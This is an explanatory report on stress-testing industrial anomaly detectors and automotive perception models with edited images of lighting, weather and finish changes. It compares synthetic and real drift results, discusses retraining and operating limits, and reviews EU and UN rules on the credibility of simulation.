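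Suppose the scores of good parts are normally distributed with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2, and those of defective parts with a mean of 28 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 24.65 rejects 1% of the good parts and about 95% of the defective ones, and AUROC is 99.8%. If a new lamp adds 1.84 to every score, AUROC doesn't change because the parts stay in the same order, but the old threshold now rejects 8% of the good parts. If half the parts are inspected under each lamp, the AUROC for all of them together falls only to 99.5%.

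If every score rose by the same amount, the factory could raise the threshold to match. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, report that scores rise unevenly across patches, so the ranking of the parts can also change. A stress test should therefore report both AUROC and the false alarm rate at the threshold the factory uses, which the tester must set before looking at the edited images.

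### Real changes of lighting, background and viewpoint

The Aero-engine Blade Anomaly Detection dataset, AeBAD, contains real photographs taken under changed conditions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*, photographed blades from aircraft engines and full-size replicas. The 521 training images show good blades against black, grey or blue backgrounds. One test set uses the same conditions as the training images, and three others change the background, the lighting or the camera position. The changed camera positions mirror those used in training.

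The table gives the AUROC of four detectors. RD4AD trains a student network to reproduce a fixed network's features on good parts, then scores a new part by how much the two networks' features differ. NSA trains on good images with artificial defects pasted in. MMR, the paper's own method, learns to predict the features of hidden patches from the visible ones.

| Detector | Same conditions | New background | New lighting | New viewpoint |
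|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 75.2 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 60.1 |
| RD4AD | 82.4 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 71.9 |
| NSA | 66.5 | 48.8 | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| MMR | 85.6 | 84.4 | 88.8 | 79.9 |

A new viewpoint lowered PatchCore's AUROC by 15 points, probably because it shows sides of the blade that are missing from the memory bank. New lighting lowered it by less than a point, and RD4AD and MMR scored higher under new lighting. The test sets contain different photographs, so the lighting set may have had more obvious defects. The lighting itself is unlikely to have made defects easier to find. The lighting set also has only 75 images of good blades, which gives PatchCore's AUROC an uncertainty of about ±6 points. The viewpoint result is too large to be chance, but the small differences for PatchCore under new lighting and backgrounds could be.

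AUROC also does not fully reflect the harm. Zhang and colleagues found that when conditions changed, all the detectors they examined gave normal areas higher anomaly scores, which led to many false alarms. PatchCore's heat maps marked undamaged parts of the blade as defective.

The blades do not appear in a fixed place, so many of NSA's artificial defects landed on the background during training, and its AUROC fell to chance when the background changed. If a detector similarly reacts to the conveyor belt behind a part, the factory may be able to fix the problem simply by cropping the belt out of the picture.

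MVTec AD 2 tests unfamiliar lighting on a wider range of products. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck et al., 2025) introduced it as a harder successor to MVTec AD, for years the standard test in this field. MVTec, the company behind both datasets, says the new one has eight inspection tasks and more than 8,000 images, and that some lighting in the test images may not appear in the training images. *SuperAD* (2025) lists at least four kinds of lighting per task: regular, underexposed, overexposed and with additional lamps.

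MVTec AD 2 includes one test set with regular lighting and another with mixed lighting. *SuperAD* reports that the MSFlow detector's AU-PRO score fell by 51.1% from the regular set to the mixed one. AU-PRO measures how much of each defective region the detector marks. This version counts only settings that wrongly mark at most 5% of the good pixels, so extra false alarms reduce the score sharply.

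Scores also fall sharply from the older dataset to the newer one, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of lighting. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites a fall in PatchCore's AU-PRO from 92.7% on MVTec AD to 53.8% on MVTec AD 2, computed over thresholds that mark up to 30% of good pixels as defective, but cautions that the products, defects and image shapes also changed. MVTec AD 2 includes transparent and reflective objects, which would be difficult under any lighting.

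PatchCore's AUROC is 99.1 on the original MVTec AD and averages 69.6 under AeBAD's three changed conditions, a gap of 29.5 points. About 24 of those points come from AeBAD's harder product and its defects, because PatchCore scores only 75.2 on AeBAD even without any change of conditions.

### Synthetic and real drift in one study

*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) tests eight detectors on synthetic and real changes, which it calls drift. The synthetic test uses 12 product types from three datasets. Each test image receives one random alteration from each of one or two of three groups: blur or noise, changes of colour or shadow, and small changes of rotation, cropping or perspective. The real test uses AeBAD and averages the results for new backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. The table shows AUROC.

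| Detector | Before synthetic drift | After | Drop | Before real drift | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 | 74.4 | 17.2 | 71.9 | 70.3 | 1.6 |
| RD4AD | 90.7 | 48.6 | 42.1 | 80.7 | 77.0 | 3.7 |
| MMR | 91.2 | 65.2 | 26.0 | 84.8 | 81.8 | 3.0 |
| CSFlow | 87.9 | 59.4 | 28.5 | 63.7 | 56.3 | 7.4 |
| MSFlow | 87.9 | 53.6 | 34.3 | 62.2 | 50.7 | 11.5 |
| SimpleNet | 80.7 | 56.5 | 24.2 | 60.4 | 52.1 | 8.3 |
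| DRAEM | 77.6 | 52.4 | 25.2 | 59.6 | 54.8 | 4.8 |
| GLASS | 86.3 | 55.9 | 30.4 | 72.7 | 55.6 | 17.1 |

The average drop is about four times as large under synthetic drift as under real drift, but the two halves of the table describe different products, so this ratio doesn't measure how much synthetic drift exaggerates the harm. The product alone makes a large difference. The same random alterations lowered PatchCore's score by 7.7 points on one of the three synthetic datasets and by 25.5 on another. AeBAD's training images also show blades at different positions and sizes and against three backgrounds, so its detectors had already been trained to tolerate some variation.

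Nobody matched the severity of the synthetic and real changes either. The synthetic changes could halve the brightness or raise it by half, and could also change the perspective. Nobody has measured AeBAD's lighting changes on the same scale. If the photographers moved a lamp only slightly, a good simulation would also have predicted a small drop in performance.

The scoring also differs. The synthetic test computed one AUROC over images with different alterations, so a darkened good part could get a higher anomaly score than a defective part in an unaltered image. For AeBAD, the researchers scored each of the three changes separately and then averaged the results. The drop on real images therefore leaves out most of the harm from comparing scores across conditions. The average also hides the viewpoint result, by far PatchCore's worst in the earlier AeBAD experiment.

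Low starting scores also limit some of the real drops. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50, so MSFlow, which started at 62.2 on AeBAD, could lose only 12.2 points before reaching chance level, and it lost 11.5. PatchCore's small drop does not show that it was ready for use on blades, because with the threshold set to miss 2% of the defective blades, it passed only 11.7% of the good ones before the drift and 15.2% after.

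Comparing the detectors' rankings avoids some of these problems, since a difference in severity need not change the order. Kendall's tau, the rank agreement measure used earlier, is only 0.29 between the two sets of drops, and a random order of eight detectors would score at least that high about one time in five. Much of the disagreement comes from RD4AD, which had the largest drop under synthetic drift and the third smallest under real drift. Baitieva and colleagues suggest that it relies on an early layer of the network that PatchCore leaves out, which might make it sensitive to noise and other fine detail. A buyer who used the synthetic scores would have chosen PatchCore and rejected RD4AD first, but on the real changes MMR scored highest and RD4AD came second.

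A factory could compare the two kinds of drift directly by photographing the same parts under the old lamp and the new one, then editing the old photographs to match the new lamp's measured brightness and direction.

### Missing and wrongly combined parts

A part can also be defective without surface damage, for example because a screw is missing or a bottle has the wrong label. Researchers call these defects logical anomalies. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) tested whether detectors still find these anomalies when the lighting or camera position changes. They darkened test images by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrank them by 5%, 10% or 15% to imitate a more distant camera. Neither change adds or removes a part, so the right answer stays the same.

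The researchers also used an image editor to create defects for training. A person describes a correct product, for instance a box with exactly one pushpin in each of 15 compartments. The language model GPT-5 proposes 20 ways to violate the description and writes an editing instruction for each, such as adding a second pushpin to one compartment. Gemini 3 Pro Image applies the instructions to photographs of good products, and people check the results with help from a vision-language model. A classifier then learns to separate the good images from the edited ones. Unlike PatchCore, it does not compare a new image with stored images of good parts.

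The table shows AUROC averaged over five products. The middle column averages the separate scores for the six changed conditions. The last column gives a single AUROC for a mixture of images, each randomly assigned to one of the six conditions or left unchanged.

| Detector | Unchanged images | Each condition separately | Mixed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 75.0 | 68.1 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 85.6 | 62.3 |
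| LogSAD | 89.2 | 77.5 | 73.9 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 68.3 | 65.7 |
| Classifier trained on edited defects | 93.2 | 92.8 | 92.5 |

The two columns for changed images show two kinds of failure. CSAD lost 22.7 points even when all the images shared one condition, so it had become worse at telling good products from defective ones, which changing the threshold cannot fix. SALAD lost 10.8 points within single conditions and another 23.3 when conditions were mixed. It still ranked products fairly well within any one condition, but its scores shifted so much between conditions that no single threshold suited them all. A factory could recover part of SALAD's loss by measuring the brightness and using a separate threshold for each level.

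The classifier in the last row was trained without darkened or shrunken images, so its loss of 0.7 points is impressive. A second version, trained with such images, scored 94.9 on the unchanged images and 94.1 on the mixture. But the cause of the robustness is uncertain, because Efe and Temizel trained the classifier on images with added blur, noise and rotation, and ran the other detectors as released. Training those detectors on similarly varied images of good parts might have narrowed the gap. The researchers acknowledge that the added variation may have helped. They make no claim about real lighting changes, which also bring sensor noise and uneven illumination.

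CSAD and SALAD still performed best on unchanged images, so a factory with an enclosed camera and steady lighting might reasonably prefer one of them.

### Using edits to cancel a change of lighting

*NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) uses simple edits to learn how lighting and background affect a detector, then removes much of that effect from the detector's scores. As in RD4AD, a student network learns to reproduce a fixed network's features on defect-free parts. For each image patch, the residual r is the difference between the two networks' features, and a large residual suggests a defect.

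The researchers edit photographs of good parts by changing the brightness, contrast, colour or shading, or by filling the background with another colour or noise. They record how each edit moves the fixed network's features. Because the part is the same before and after, the movement comes almost entirely from the edit. From these movements, the software finds 32 main directions among the 768 dimensions of the feature space. If V is the matrix of those directions, the corrected residual is

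r′ = r − VVᵀr

This removes the part of the residual that lies along the 32 directions, including in photographs taken under real lamps that are new to the software. It needs no defective parts and no images from the new conditions.

On AeBAD, the correction raised the average AUROC from 86.7 to 91.0. The corrected detector scored 90.6 under the original conditions, 95.6 with new backgrounds, 91.7 with new lighting and 86.0 from new viewpoints. The lowest score is unsurprising, because none of the edits imitated a new viewpoint. Since the test photographs are real, the improvement is evidence that even crude edits of brightness and background can capture something useful about real changes. It does not show that a threshold chosen under the original lighting would still work under new lighting, because AUROC does not measure performance at any particular threshold.

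The correction helps other detectors less. Adding it to PatchCore raised the average on AeBAD from 68.5 to 70.0, but removing four times as many directions lowered the average to 67.7. Han and colleagues' method, SPARC, instead uses up to eight photographs of good parts taken under the new conditions. It raised PatchCore's AUROC from 68.7 to 83.6 on MVTec AD 2, but only from 64.1 to 66.3 on AeBAD. PatchCore's uncorrected average on AeBAD varies from 64.1 to 71.0 across three papers, which is more than either correction gained on that dataset, so a buyer should compare results only within one paper.

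### When a new finish is the defect

Cao and colleagues also found that defects and harmless changes produce similar residuals in these networks. On AeBAD, the 32 directions accounted for 42.0% of the residual in defective patches and 42.1% in good ones, measured by squared length. Random sets of 32 directions would account for about 4%. The correction still works because it shrinks both kinds of residual by similar proportions, but the direction of a residual does not show whether a change in lighting or a defect caused it.

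The study did not test material changes, which probably pose a harder version of the same problem. Changing the lighting never makes a part defective, but a new surface finish may be either an approved variant or a fault the system should catch. One of the four defects in AeBAD is ablation, in which hot gas wears away the surface of a blade. Asking an image editor for a "heat-worn metal finish" could therefore turn a picture of a good blade into one of a defective blade, and a detector would be right to reject it.

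The tester and the quality engineer, who knows what the drawing and the customer allow, can go through the planned edits one at a time and write down a verdict and a reason for each. Here is an invented example for an aluminium pump housing:

| Edit | Expected answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whole housing changes from brushed to polished | Good | The drawing allows both finishes |
| One polished patch on a brushed housing | Defect | Suggests wear or rework |
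| Slightly darker grey all over | Good, up to the darkest approved sample | Alloy batches vary |
| Brown tint near the flange | Defect | Suggests overheating |
| Black housing with silver cover | Defect | Each colour is allowed, but not together |
| Fine matte texture on the sealing face | Undecided | Depends on roughness, which the photograph may not show |

The first two rows use the same material, so the rule for a polished finish has to say where on the part it may appear and in what combination, as Efe and Temizel's product descriptions do for components. An image editor has no exact setting for "slightly darker", so for gradual changes such as the darker grey, the engineer can supply real parts at the limit of what is acceptable. The tester photographs them and checks that the edited images fall on the intended side of that limit. Undecided edits stay out of the score until somebody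 has measured a real part.

Once the correct verdict for each finish is written down, the tester can count false alarms on the permitted finishes and missed defects on the forbidden ones. A detector trained only on brushed housings may well reject every polished one. This is how it was designed to behave, but the polished finish is permitted, so the factory has a false alarm rate of 100% on it.

The tester should also check that existing defects remain visible on a new finish. An editor that turns a scratched brushed housing into a polished one may remove the scratch when it redraws the metal, and a detector that then passes the part is correct. A keep mask over the scratch prevents this but leaves a strip of brushed metal around it, and the detector may react to the strip. The tester can check for this by making the same masked edit on a good housing. If the detector rejects that one too,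 its rejection of the scratched housing is not evidence that it can detect scratches on polished metal.

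## Using the results to retrain models, set operating limits and support safety claims

Suppose a car's pedestrian detector fails on images edited to add fog, and real photographs confirm that fog is the cause. The team could collect and label real fog images, retrain the detector on edited ones, add a sensor that works better in fog, or stop the car from operating in fog. It could also combine these options, for example by keeping its cars out of fog for one winter while it gathers images for the next version.

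The right choice depends partly on what has changed. According to Ferreira and colleagues, noise-removal software and backup sensors can help when weather degrades the image, but not when the objects look unfamiliar, such as pedestrians in winter clothes. If a dog crosses the road and the model has no class for dogs, it can't identify the dog correctly even in a perfect image. Developers then have to add the class and retrain, or have the model reject objects it doesn't recognise.

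### Training on synthetic weather

Retraining on edited images is attractive because they can reuse the original photographs' labels. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, tested whether it helps in real bad weather. They replayed simulated drives under different weather and used the matched images to train a network that turns clear photographs into foggy, rainy or night-time ones. To build the training set, they applied this network to the clear photographs in ACDC, then added images made with simple filters and simulator images restyled by a diffusion model. The set contained no labelled photographs of real bad weather, although the team matched some colours to 20 unlabelled frames of each condition.

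A segmentation model called REIN, retrained on this set, reached a mean overlap (mIoU) of 78.57% on ACDC's real bad-weather test photographs. The published score for REIN is 77.6%. That model had probably not trained on ACDC's clear photographs, however, so synthetic weather may not explain the whole difference of about one point. ACDC's validation photographs allow a better comparison, because there every version of the model had trained on the same clear photographs:

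| Added to the clear photographs | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| Simple filters | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Full synthetic set | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Real bad weather | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

Synthetic images gave about three-fifths of the benefit of real ones at night, a sixth in snow, a tenth in rain and none in fog. Across all the bad-weather photographs, the score rose only from 75.1 to 75.5. Most of the gain in the last column comes from clear photographs, which is useful but was not the aim. Simple filters did about as well as the full set in every kind of bad weather, so the simulator and the two networks apparently added little there.

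Synthetic images can also make a model worse. When Shapiro and colleagues trained an object detector on plain simulator images, its average precision was 29.9. Adding versions of those images restyled by one diffusion model lowered it to 20.6. The choice of real images also matters. The detector scored 44.6 in fog after training with real fog photographs, but about 51 after training with real rain or snow photographs instead. ACDC's fog photographs contain fewer difficult objects, so they may have taught the detector less. A team whose detector fails in fog should therefore collect varied and difficult scenes, not only foggy ones.

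*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that combine lidar with 4D radar, which measures height and speed as well as distance and direction. It uses K-Radar, a collection of real drives in normal weather, overcast skies, fog, rain, sleet, light snow and heavy snow. Its method, DCDA, uses the radar as a guide to make weather-degraded lidar features more like clear-weather features.

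In one experiment, the detectors trained on normal recordings and on copies with synthetic light fog, light snow and wet ground. Across the six real conditions other than normal, DCDA then averaged 58.8 out of 100 for locating cars as seen from above, and the best older detector, L4DR, averaged 56.1. The study has no version trained on normal weather alone, so these scores don't show whether the synthetic weather helped.

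In a second experiment, the training data included synthetic light fog but no synthetic snow or wet ground, and all four detectors scored 4.6 to 7.6 points lower on the same real conditions than in the first. Three of the four also scored lower on a stricter measure that requires the right height as well. The evidence is indirect, but more varied synthetic weather probably helped, unless the two training sets also differed in size. Real data again did better. After training on real rain and sleet, DCDA averaged 69.2 over the six conditions, although those six include rain and sleet.

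Adding a sensor also has limits. All the detectors had radar, yet the best score in real heavy snow was about 38, compared with 68 for the same detector in normal weather. Applying DCDA's correction to every frame raised processing time from about 30 to 71 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 60 centimetres in that added time.

### Keeping the test separate from the training

If the team retrains the detector on the edited images that exposed a failure, a good score on those images may only mean that the detector has memorised them. New images from the same editor are only a slightly better test. If the editor draws snow with a faint repeating texture, for example, the detector can learn to ignore the texture, which raises its score on the editor's images without helping in real snow. Similarly, Taori and colleagues' classifier trained on altered colours gained almost nothing on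 video frames.

A good test score also becomes weaker evidence the more often a team uses the same images to choose between models, even if it never trains on them. Suppose a team retrains ten times and keeps the version with the best score. If all ten are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the chosen version's score will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

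One safeguard is to test with a different editor from the one used for training. A team that trained on fog from a diffusion model could test on fog computed from the physical equation, which is unlikely to have the same flaws. If the score rises only on the diffusion model's fog, the detector has probably learned that model's artifacts.

Another is to hold out some conditions. In the K-Radar study, Li and colleagues held out types of weather, levels of severity, or both. Their snow results show that holding out severity alone can mislead. In synthetic heavy snow, L4DR scored 22 after training with synthetic light fog, and 34 when the training also included light snow and wet ground. Real data showed no such gain. In real heavy snow, L4DR scored 31 after training on real light snow, and 32 after training on real rain and sleet. The two comparisons differ somewhat, since sleet is more like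 snow than fog is. Still, light and heavy snow from one simulator may share features that real light and heavy snow do not.

The most important safeguard is a test set of real images from the shifted conditions that nobody uses for training, for choosing between versions or for adjusting the editor. The team should run it only before a release and record each use. The team also needs real clear-weather images with similar objects for comparison, because a difference in the objects can make fog appear to improve detection. In ACDC, the detector trained on all the real conditions scored 53.0 in fog and 32.3 in clear weather, because the clear-weather photographs contain smaller and more difficult objects.

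### Setting an operating limit

If retraining doesn't help enough, the manufacturer can narrow the operational design domain. A severity curve from edited images suggests where to put the limit, but the team has to correct the curve for any difference between edited and real weather. Suppose a detector misses 1% of nearby pedestrians in clear air, and the team will accept 5%. In edited fog it misses 2% at a visibility of 200 metres, 4% at 100 and 9% at 50, which suggests a limit of 100 metres. If real photographs show that real fog adds twice as many misses as edited fog, the rates become 3%, 7% and 17%, and the limit should be 200 metres.

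The car must also reliably detect when it has reached the limit and have a planned response. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, calls this plan a control strategy. It can include a lower maximum speed as well as a safe stop. A slower car needs less distance to brake, so it can rely on detecting pedestrians at closer range, where fog hides less of them.

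A factory has an easier task because it controls the conditions. It can enclose the camera, fix the lamps in place and photograph a grey reference patch beside each part. If the patch is brighter or darker than in any of the tests, the system stops inspecting parts until somebody checks the lamps.

### From error rates to a risk estimate

Like the yearly fall in accuracy in the earlier snow example, the overall error rate is a sum weighted by how often each condition occurs. Suppose 90% of the pedestrians a car meets are in clear weather, 8% in rain and 2% in fog, and the detector misses 1%, 4% and 20% of them:

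0.90 × 1% + 0.08 × 4% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.62%

Fog accounts for only 2% of the encounters but a quarter of the misses. If the 20% came from edited images and real fog is twice as bad, the overall rate is

0.90 × 1% + 0.08 × 4% + 0.02 × 40% = 2.02%

The total miss rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points, although the detector now misses two in five pedestrians in fog. The team should therefore report the rate for each condition beside the total. If the team keeps the car out of fog, the miss rate for the remaining encounters is 1.22 / 0.98, or about 1.24%.

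Errors in the weather frequencies can matter just as much. In a foggy valley where fog accounts for 6% of encounters and clear weather for 86%, the original error rates give an overall error rate of 2.38%. The team should also base the frequencies on pedestrians encountered rather than hours driven, because fewer people may be walking in heavy rain.

These figures are not crash rates, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect them in the next, and another sensor may also detect them. To calculate the risk from misses, the team has to estimate how often a miss leads to a collision and how serious the injuries would be. A miss is probably more likely to lead to a collision in fog, because the car has less time to correct the mistake.

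Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. If a detector fails on a share p of images, the chance that it passes 3,000 independent ones is

(1 − p)^3000

If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 edited images would be about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but only for images made from the same kind of photographs with the same editor, severity and filter. The test doesn't measure performance in real fog, where the same detector could still miss a fifth of the pedestrians.

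The images may not be independent either. If the 3,000 are 30 edits of each of 100 photographs, and the edits of one photograph nearly always succeed or fail together, the test provides little more evidence than 100 independent images would, and the bound is about 3%. The tester needs real photographs to get a bound that applies to real fog. If the detector passes all of 60 independent photographs of real fog, its failure rate on photographs of that kind is below 5%, at the same confidence. This bound is much weaker than the one 3,000 independent edits would give.

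### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448 (2022), one of two technical standards that cover failures like these, deals with hazards that arise without a fault, for example when a camera works as designed but cannot show a pedestrian in fog. Manufacturers following it identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, test the known ones, and argue that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. Simulation is an accepted method. Edited images suit the known conditions best, because someone has to specify a condition before an editor can add it to an image.

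ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles. To follow it, a team sets safety requirements for the component, uses data that suit them, and gives a reasoned argument that the component meets them. A team that tests on edited images would need to explain where the images came from, what flaws they have and which requirement they are used to test. The specification is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

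EU law is more specific about simulation. The 2022 regulation is in force, with amendments from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The amendments took effect on 24 March 2026 and, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), remove the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer can get approved. The 2022 text asks about five properties of any virtual tool that a manufacturer uses to validate a driving system. It doesn't mention image editors by name, but for one that adds fog, the manufacturer could offer evidence like this:

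| Property | Question for a fog editor | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can it do, and what are the risks? | Daytime fog with 100 to 600 metres of visibility; no night scenes |
| Accuracy | How well does it reproduce real data? | Drops in edited and real fog for several detectors |
| Correctness | Are its data and methods sound? | Checks for missing pedestrians and wrong distances |
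| Usability | What training do its users need? | Written instructions and trained reviewers |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit the vehicle and its operating conditions? | Tests with the vehicle's own camera on its planned routes |

The result of this assessment defines the limits within which the manufacturer may use the tool, which the European Commission calls the envelope. The manufacturer must also store every version of the tool that produced data for certification, and be able to trace the data to the version that produced it. This would be difficult with an image editor offered only as an online service, because its owner can change the model at any time. A UN regulation on driver-assistance systems has a similar annex on the credibility of virtual tools.

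On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). Their evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real-world trials (WAM, *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to session reports in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the rules rely less on fixed pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) and monitoring once the cars are on the road.

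The same requirements exist in two legal forms, one of which is UN Regulation 185 (UNECE, 2026). Countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. WAM reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites a UN official who expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible because the agreement behind the regulation gives countries six months to object. Regulation 185 was therefore probably not yet in force in early December 2026.

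The other form is a Global Technical Regulation, established on 24 June according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). It does not bind manufacturers by itself. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, each country in the agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, but can decline if it explains why. The guidance on applying the rules, which covers simulation credibility, was still a draft in September, and UNECE expected a vote in March.

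The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and thresholds set in advance, using data that represent the intended setting. The Act doesn't rule out edited images, but developers who rely on them must show that they represent real conditions. These requirements apply to cars indirectly, because the EU must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

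Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the high-risk requirements were to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the current text of the Act for the dates that apply to them.

For factories, the main question is whether the camera protects people. A camera that sorts scratched castings usually has no safety function, but one that stops a robot when somebody steps too close does. The EU's 2006 machinery directive has no specific requirements for machine learning or simulated images. The new Machinery Regulation, due to replace it on 20 January 2027, will require an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

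### How much weight simulated evidence should carry

London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* presents simulation as an essential part of the safety case. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software, and was writing about a draft of the UN rules. The title is overstated, since the Global Technical Regulation becomes law only where a country adopts it. But a careful critic might also make the demands the article describes. The draft requires quality in proportion to the risk rather than a fixed level of realism. Manufacturers must estimate their simulation's errors, state its limits and explain any differences from real results.

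There is a good case for giving evidence from synthetic edits substantial weight. Nobody can safely arrange for a child to run in front of a car in dense fog, and a track test covers only a few combinations of road, weather and traffic. Physical tests can also be unrealistic, as the June 2026 rainfall study found with sprinklers. If approval depended on real recordings alone, the rarest and most dangerous conditions would get the least testing.

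The first reason for caution is that the manufacturer produces the evidence. It chooses the scenarios, the editor and the filter, and may have trained its system on images from a similar generator, in which case the training and test images would share the same mistakes. This concern resembles Koopman's objection that one AI system cannot supply the ground truth for another. The FIA, the international motoring federation, also warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating the new rules as "the definitive validation" of the technology, though it is not referring to simulation in particular.

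Regulators can reduce this problem by choosing some of the tests themselves. UN material reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, allows an assessor to ask for more evidence and to vary the scenarios, including at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain, as long as the manufacturer's tools can handle them. An assessor could ask for fog at a visibility the manufacturer has not tested, or supply photographs its engineers have never seen. Monitoring on the road later lets the manufacturer compare the misses it predicted in fog with those that occur, but by then the public is already exposed to the error.

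The EU's idea of an envelope offers a workable compromise. If several detectors lose about as much accuracy in edited fog as in real fog, in daylight and at visibilities from 100 to 600 metres, an authority can reasonably accept thousands of edited images within those limits in place of more real ones. It should use edited images of fog at night or at 50 metres' visibility only to find failures. This distinction is more important with generators like the Waymo World Model, because they can produce conditions for which there are no real recordings to compare against.
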